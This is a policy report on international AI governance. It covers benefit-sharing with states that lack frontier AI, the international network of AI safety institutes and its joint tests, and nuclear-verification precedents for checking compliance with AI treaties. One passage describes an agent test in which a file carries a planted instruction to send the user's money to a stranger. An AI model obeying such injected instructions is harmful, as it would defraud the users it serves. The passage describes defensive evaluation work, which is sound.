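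Promises to share future profits are the hardest to believe. A company that pledged a tenth of its annual profits above $100 billion would owe $5 billion on profits of $150 billion, but nothing if it could move enough of those profits to a subsidiary the pledge didn't cover. Governments may not be much more reliable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that, unless members can switch off each other's chips, reputation would be the main thing holding great powers to an AI agreement. Reputation matters most to them if they still gain from trading with states that lack advanced AI, which is uncertain. If AI made poorer countries less useful as trading partners, great powers would have less to lose by breaking promises to them just as the payments fell due.

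Shares given to a state when it joins would be safer than a pledge because the state would own them immediately and could sell them, though their value could still fall.

### Reserving benefits for members

Benefits give states a reason to join an agreement only if they depend on membership. A small country that gets the protection, the cheap models and the development money either way has no reason to accept inspectors. Clare and colleagues list conditional access as one reason leading states might want to share benefits, along with winning customers from China and making it less frightening to lose the AI race. A treaty could also pay in stages, with a little money for signing and much more for registering chips and admitting inspectors.

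Some benefits are poorly suited to being conditional on safety commitments. AI tools for defending networks or detecting new pandemics are less risky to share than most things a country could offer, but it would be foolish to withhold an outbreak detector from a country where the next outbreak might start. Conditions also work only if suppliers all impose them. If the United States demanded safety commitments in exchange for its AI and China didn't, many governments would take the Chinese offer, at least for models. A split among uranium exporters in the late 1970s similarly weakened the pressure on nuclear holdouts.

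The most serious objection is that benefits from the leading powers would keep other states dependent on them. Clare and colleagues accept that some arrangements would let the leading states influence the recipients, and add that the leading states may consider this an advantage. A government whose schools and tax offices run on a foreign model would find it hard to oppose the supplier, including on changes to the treaty. Training engineers creates less dependence because they keep their skills after the program ends, though some will emigrate.

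Most of these countries already rely on foreign AI, so refusing the benefits wouldn't make them independent. Some dependence is also necessary to enforce a conditional offer. If members could easily replace the benefits, threatening to withdraw them would be useless against a member that broke the rules. A treaty could still bar the supplier from cutting off a member unless a body that includes recipient states had confirmed that the member breached the treaty. Neither MIRI's draft nor Belfield's outline contains such a rule, though a government worried about dependence might value it more than larger benefits.

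### What governments have offered so far

None of the chips, training or money that governments offered in the cases above was a reward for joining an AI safety agreement. China's training places come closest, but WAICO, the organization China launched alongside them, has no safety rules for its members. Some people in Washington wanted safety commitments in return for chips, but the conditions the United States is known to have set were about other matters.

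Proposals for sharing AI more widely have mostly come without safety conditions. Guterres presented his fund as help for developing countries. Before the 2025 Paris summit, its French organizer, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. As Belfield describes them, neither was a payment for accepting safety rules.

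A government may have made a conditional offer in private or in little-noticed talks. A public offer would be premature because no treaty limiting advanced AI exists yet. The United States could make the most attractive offer because it has most of the chips, but it rejects the kind of treaty that the offer would encourage others to join.

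## Safety institutes in countries without frontier AI

Governments can include other states in technical safety work without a treaty. Since 2024, several countries with no company developing frontier AI, the most advanced kind, have tested models alongside countries that have one. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually does this work. Taking part has given Singapore real standing and Kenya a little. But neither country can decide who sees a new model first, and there is no good evidence that participation has changed any government's position on safety rules.

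### A network of ten

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member and the only one that isn't rich.

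In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits the narrower aim of agreeing on how to measure what AI systems do. Members leave their governments to decide how to respond to the results.

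The United States no longer leads the network but still shapes much of its work. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the institute, wrote afterwards that the emerging consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests." In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside testers, which draws most notably on NIST's guidance. It covers choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs.

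Smaller members contribute their own papers, whose advice is not binding. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it. France's institute advised testers with little money or computing power to begin by asking what decision a test would inform.

### Kenya, Singapore and India

Kenya joined the network without having an institute. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy on technology, represented it in San Francisco. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data* (Ogada, 2026) reports that a draft national policy of July 2026 promises a Kenya AI Safety Institute, which would check high-risk systems for bias and security before wide use. According to Techpoint Africa, the institute would also test models, deliberately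 try to make them misbehave, and track incidents. Nearly two years after Kenya joined the network, the institute was still a plan and had no staff or budget of its own.

Singapore has a working institute at Nanyang Technological University, inside a research center that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. That money was for the whole center, and the government doesn't appear to publish a separate budget or headcount for the institute. Only Singapore and Britain have helped lead all three of the network's joint tests.

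India announced its institute in January 2025. It spreads its research across universities and advises the government but doesn't regulate companies. Its money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program worth about 104 billion rupees on paper. The part of the program called Safe and Trusted AI gets about 0.2% of that, a fifth of what goes to overheads, according to veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary answer of February 2026. This is about 210 million rupees, or a little over $2 million, over five years, and the institute has to share it with other projects. Britain gave the body that became its institute £100 million at the start.

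Like safety, other parts of the Indian program are short of money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives figures for actual and planned spending in the program's first three years that add up to about 18 billion rupees, or 18% of the five-year total. But it also puts the program's computing subsidies at more than 11 billion rupees, over 85% of which is for Indian generative AI models. These subsidies are roughly fifty times the whole safety allocation, as one would expect from a threshold state that wants to catch up.

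India isn't a member of the network, although members planned to continue their discussions at the summit India hosted in February 2026. It isn't clear whether India declined to join or was never asked.

### What the joint tests involved

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's small pilot in November 2024. The pilot used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, so no institute needed special access. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Kenya contributed, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

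The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. All ten members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that Singapore led, on fraud and leaks of private information.

The testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. A third kind was vague in a risky way, such as a request to email someone when two contacts had the same name. All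 the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

| Member | Main contributions to the third exercise |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the main fraud and privacy tests, wrote the grading guides, led the analysis |
| Kenya | Wrote 10 new fraud tasks and their tools; provided Kiswahili expertise |
| France | Supplied 13 tasks from an existing benchmark; tried another model and different grading instructions |
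| South Korea | Varied the models' settings and sizes; checked the English grading |
| Australia and Japan | Checked the English grading |
| United Kingdom | Led a separate set of cybersecurity tests |
| European Union | One of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests |

Every institute also graded results in at least one language. Kenya contributed only ten of the roughly eighty fraud tasks, but the other members mostly adapted theirs from public collections.

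The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. The best scores in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were around 99%. Not every failure reflects dangerous behavior, since an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or misusing the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and small differences between languages mean little.

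The most useful finding for Kenya was that two other AI models, grading the same results as the human graders, disagreed with them in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI graders were usually too lenient. For now, a developer can't simply use another model to check safety in Kiswahili. It needs people who speak the language, and Kenya has such people even if it lacks chips.

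### Who sees models before release

Testing a model before release matters more than testing it afterwards, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. The United States and Britain have the best access to unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release, and Britain's institute has tested such models for years.

Even Britain's access depended on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until American officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already declined to submit its latest model that month (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The White House reversed its position in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister,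 Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Other members have looser arrangements. Anthropic has promised to share findings about new capabilities with Australia's institute and take part in joint evaluations. Japan's institute agreed in October 2025 to exchange information with Anthropic on testing methods, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement*. Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026 and another with Anthropic in October. The second provides for technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models, according to Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026). Technical exchanges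 can vary widely in substance, and the announcements in these three countries include no promise of access before release.

Kenya's agreement is even vaguer. In September 2026, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). There are no reports that India's institute gets early access to foreign models.

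The day before the Anthropic signing, Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, said his country and several others had asked frontier companies for greater transparency and early warning of threats (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). Singapore's work on testing didn't exempt it from the US chip rule of November 2026, described earlier.

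### Two panels of experts

States can also help assess the evidence on AI, which requires neither chips nor secret models. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could go wrong. About thirty governments, including those of China, India and Kenya, nominated experts to an advisory panel for the first edition, published in January 2025. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include.

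The report reaches officials in countries without frontier AI. Kimaiyo (2026) writes in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that policymakers and academics heard its 2026 findings at a Kenyan university that September, while the government was working on its AI policy. This gave the report some influence in Kenya, but it did not give Kenya a say in the report.

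The UN's scientific panel on AI gives poorer countries a more equal place. Its 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026. No more than two may share a nationality, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Members serve as individuals, so a Kenyan scientist on the panel would not represent Kenya's government. They may assess the evidence but may not recommend policies.

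| | Who takes part | Can they decide the content? | Do they test models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Ten members' institutes or offices | Yes, jointly, though the US and UK do much of the drafting | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts whom about thirty governments nominate | No, they advise the writers | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals from around the world | Yes | No |

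The institute network has the fewest members of the three, but it is the only one that produces its own test results. The UN panel is much more representative but has to rely on what companies and well-equipped institutes choose to publish.

### Does a seat bring influence?

Supporters think participation builds skills and gives a country a say before the rules are fixed. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku calls Kenya's diplomacy a masterclass and urges other African states to pursue such seats instead of waiting for invitations. He has a professional interest in the subject because he runs an index of African AI governance, but the joint tests partly support his view. Kenyan participants wrote tasks and tools that other institutes then used. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, ran most of an international exercise. The exercise needed little computing power, since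 testing two models on 156 tasks in nine languages takes about 2,800 runs.

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, but The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* mistakenly credits Kenya with Zambia's role.

The main criticism is that members without compute or model access endorse findings that others made. This is unfair to Singapore and to Kenya's work on fraud. It applies better to the cybersecurity tests, because only three members ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Those tests are also closer to the dangers a safety treaty would address. An institute that can't run such tests or see a new model has to rely on others to judge whether the model is safe.

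Evidence that the network has changed what governments want is harder to find. The best candidate is Kenya's draft policy, which proposes an institute to do much the same work as the network. But Kenya was already interested before the network existed, having signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the first UN resolution on AI. The British High Commission also supported the drafting of the policy, according to iAfrica, and that support could explain the resemblance just as well. India set up an institute without being in the network.

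Membership in the network has not tied Kenya to the Western members. Kenya joined China's WAICO in 2026, and by September it was working with Australia and Britain on a new AI safety declaration, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The United States helped found the network but now rejects global governance of AI. Convincing evidence that technical work builds support for binding safety rules would be a government that opposed such rules, joined the work and then came to accept them. None of the ten members has publicly done that.

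### Who is left out

Most of the states that would need to cooperate in a chip-based agreement aren't in the network. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the Gulf states host or want large data centers, but none of them are members, and neither is India.

China's absence from the network matters most. Its counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched in February 2025. The association would be an awkward fit because it isn't a single government laboratory like Britain's institute, but the network already accepts Kenya, which has no institute yet. Chinese experts do take part in the International AI Safety Report.

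The network's members can download and test China's open models without Chinese help, but they have no access to models that Chinese companies haven't released. They also have no agreed way to compare their results with Chinese ones. Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to compare testing methods in their own talks. If they do, the two biggest AI powers could settle how to test advanced models without Kenya or Singapore taking part.

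## Giving excluded states a part in verification

Safety institutes measure what AI models can do, but an agreement would also need verification, which means checking that its members keep their promises. States without advanced chips could do some of this checking, and might even inspect the countries that have them. Nuclear arms control offers some precedents. Britain and Norway practised how a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could verify the dismantling of a warhead, and dozens of non-nuclear states host monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban. Wide participation probably makes the findings easier to believe, but there is little sign that it brings reluctant states into an agreement.

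### The UK-Norway exercise

Inspectors can't confirm that a warhead has been dismantled by looking at it, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others get the bomb and the warhead's design is a national secret. In 2007, British and Norwegian scientists began to work on this problem, with a research group called VERTIC as an independent observer. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes the project as the first of its kind between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one.

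For the main exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed kingdom that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons that Torland invited to verify the dismantling of one of the bombs. The swap kept real British secrets out of the exercise and let each side see the other's difficulties. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium. The British team toured the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantling, which took several days.

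1. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and went through a metal detector. Inside, they could use only the hosts' equipment and numbered notepads.
2. They swept the room for hidden radioactive material and sealed it. They set glitter in glue on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that the hosts couldn't secretly swap the seals.
3. The hosts brought in a closed container, and a device called an information barrier confirmed that it held the declared material.
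4. After each stage of the dismantling, the hosts presented the radioactive part in another container, and the inspectors repeated the test.
5. Ordinary radiation detectors confirmed that the other containers were empty of radioactive material before they left.
6. The radioactive part went into a monitored store.

The information barrier measures gamma rays and compares their energies with those of the declared material. It shows a green light if there is enough of the material and a red one if there isn't, and then deletes the measurements. The inspectors see only the light, so they need to trust the device. The two countries therefore designed it together from ordinary commercial parts, which inspectors could take away and examine.

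The light was green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the same object had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that their secrets were safe. But nobody could prove that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with. This "initialisation problem" remained unsolved, so a dishonest host could in principle have dismantled a fake.

The hosts learned that several harmless answers can together reveal a secret, and that they should perhaps see all the inspectors' requests before granting any. They also had too few escorts, so some inspectors took measurements unsupervised. The inspectors found that some seals peeled off the painted walls. Relations grew friendlier during the week, which helps build trust but can make inspectors less detached. The hosts had their own reason to cooperate, since they didn't want to be falsely accused of cheating. Afterwards,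 the participants thought that non-nuclear states would be vital to worldwide trust in such checks, and the British said the Norwegians had challenged some of their long-standing opinions. In 2010 the two countries returned to their real roles and Britain hosted a visit, according to a presentation on the website of JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency.

The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, widened the work in December 2014 by launching the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Ten years later, its members were 31 countries and the European Union, according to *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bufford, 2024). Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines take part, and Germany and France have led an exercise using a simulated warhead. China and Russia observed the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, but Hiroshima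 for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that they did not join the second. Two of the biggest nuclear powers have therefore not helped develop most of the partnership's inspection methods.

### The test ban's monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives many more countries a practical role. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its monitoring system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. Some stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO, which runs the system, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 293 stations met the technical standards by the end of 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

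A station in Namibia or Fiji sends its readings over a secure network to a data center in Vienna. Staff there combine them with readings from other stations, look for signs of an explosion, and send the raw data and their analysis to the states that have signed the treaty. Each government judges for itself whether someone has tested a bomb. Many need help with this, and since 2022 the organization has helped 17 countries, most recently Somalia and Latvia, set up or revive national centers that can use the data. It is also training future inspectors, and its trainees and practice inspectors come from 74 countries.

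Probably none of this led more countries to ratify. The treaty has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to KNDC, Kazakhstan's data center for the treaty, but many of those countries had no nuclear program to give up. Fiji ratified first, 16 days after the treaty opened for signature and months before the organization's staff started work. Access to the data also can't be much of a reward for ratifying, since a country gets it once it signs.

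The treaty still isn't in force because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. China, Russia and the United States, all among the nine, host stations, and China had a new one certified in 2025. For these three countries, hosting stations has evidently not outweighed whatever they think they would lose by ratifying.

Hosting can also be a burden. Each host must pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, which are the network's back-up earthquake sensors, and poorer countries often struggle to do so. Donors, including the European Union and Kazakhstan, have helped with repairs. Only 50 of the 89 hosts have signed an agreement on how the organization may work at their stations. An AI treaty that gave poorer states similar duties without funding them would probably lead to broken equipment and resentful hosts.

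### What AI inspectors would check

Nobody can yet look inside an advanced AI model and reliably tell an outsider what it will do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief, suggests simpler checks: how many chips a developer has, where they are, what data went into a model, and whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Chips are the most practical starting point because they are physical, countable and concentrated in large buildings. Under one scheme in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a big training run, and a cloud company would check the notice before providing the chips.

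*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computing was what the developer said it was and confirming that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. At known data centers, inspectors can look for secret computing by comparing the declared jobs with the amount of computing the chips would be expected to do. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s. At half their top speed, these chips would perform about 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to only 10²⁵, about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations are unaccounted for, enough for two secret training runs of 10²⁴ each. But the chips may have averaged 39% of their top speed instead of 50%, so the inspectors would want to see power records before accusing anyone.

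Some verification methods are much closer to use than others. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately if governments let them in. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers also need little new technology. Chips that report on their own use are harder, with expert estimates in the UN brief ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

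### Jobs for states without frontier compute

| Job | What the state would do | What it would need | Possible candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply inspectors | Count chips, check seals and cameras, interview staff | Trained people | Kenya, Brazil |
| Host a neutral data center | Provide a secure site where rivals can test each other's claims | Reliable power and both rivals' trust | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
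| Track chip shipments | Compare export, import and data center records | An honest, well-staffed customs service | Malaysia, Singapore |
| Analyse declarations | Check that chips, electricity and declared jobs add up | A few engineers and access to the data | India, Indonesia |

Transit countries are better placed to track shipments because they hold records that nobody else has. Malaysia, for instance, is the obvious country to explain why its server trade figures don't match China's.

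Analysts could also look for undeclared data centers in satellite images and public records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the detection threshold at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but this is a single study's figure, and smaller sites may be detectable too.

The neutral data center is the most ambitious of the four ideas. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains how it could work. A developer trains its model at home, on equipment that produces a digital fingerprint of the computation. The fingerprints go to the inspecting side but don't reveal the model. To prove it followed the rules, the developer later sends the real records, encrypted, to the neutral center. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints, run the inspectors' tests, report the result to both sides and delete the records. As with the colored lights in Norway,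 each side gets an answer without seeing the other's secrets. Nobody has built such a system, and some of its security problems have no publicly known solution.

### Would the great powers accept outside inspectors?

Governments and companies have long feared that inspectors would steal secrets. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up Cold War agreements and that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s. The fear is more serious for AI in one respect, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while one who learns how a warhead works still needs plutonium. Inspectors from a country that can't train such a model might be especially tempted to copy the weights.

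Inspectors don't need a model's weights to count chips or check seals. Harack and colleagues suggest barring the few who must see sensitive material from working for any government or major AI company for some years. Their most extreme option, in which inspectors live in isolated facilities for years, seems unworkable in most cases, as they admit. Precautions would also be harder to arrange where AI chips sit on military bases, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping the two apart.

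A shortage of skilled people is easier to fix. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 100 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which is tiny next to the $670 billion that American technology companies are spending on compute. Most of the work wouldn't require such senior engineers, and one body can train people from dozens of countries, as the test ban organization has done. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder, because even the best-paid experts lack a test that everyone accepts.

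Distrust between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that restraint on AI will depend on the two countries verifying each other, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* centers verification on a coalition they would lead. Neither is likely to give up a weapon or an AI project because an inspector from a third country, such as Kenya, vouches for the other's compliance.

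They may need the Kenyan inspector for a different reason. If China accused the United States of cheating, or the reverse, other members would have to decide whether to stop supplying chips or servers, and they can't easily check another country's intelligence. International bodies carried out the inspections 47% of the time in treaties with many members, against 5% in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think such inspectors' findings are harder to dismiss as political. The two powers could send their own teams and let an international team inspect the same sites. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause in AI development, so a cheater could catch up with the leading models faster each year, and the international team would have to work quickly.

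### Is a role without a vote worth having?

Excluded states may reasonably suspect that the work is for show. In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) asks whether Britain's research on verification is a real contribution or "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament." Britain had cut its arsenal substantially by then, but it let no one verify the cuts and did not apply the checks that Norway had helped design. Plant thinks the research also helped Labour leaders manage opponents of nuclear weapons in their own party, but doesn't think this was the whole motive.

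An AI agreement could treat its inspectors the same way, accepting their reports but leaving every decision to the two leading powers. One remedy is to make some consequences automatic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation, since governments rarely accuse a country backed by a great power. The agreement could also send the inspectors' findings to every member, as the test ban organization does with its data, so that the two powers would find an unfavorable report hard to hide, even if they could still ignore it.

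Harack and colleagues see no reason to think that hosting a neutral data center used only for verification would give a state much diplomatic or military power. They recommend several centers in different countries, partly so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut its center down. A host would have more leverage if the great powers also moved large amounts of their own compute there, but they might refuse for that reason.

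Giving excluded states a part in verification would answer one complaint about fairness quite well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. If Indian and Kenyan inspectors regularly counted chips in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia under an AI agreement, the states with the most compute would face the most scrutiny. Offering excluded states cheap models or training courses wouldn't achieve that.

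A part in verification wouldn't change who wrote the rules, who owns the chips or what a threshold state has to give up. Brazil and Egypt refuse stronger nuclear inspections on grounds of fairness, even though the inspectors work for an international agency they both belong to. In the earlier invented example, India would join the strict two-power treaty only if it thought punishment for staying out was at least 89% likely. If a role for its inspectors lowered the political cost *f* from 4 to 3, that figure would fall to 78%, which is still very high. The offer would do more for a government that accepts the rules but doubts that Washington and Beijing will keep them, because its own inspectors could check.
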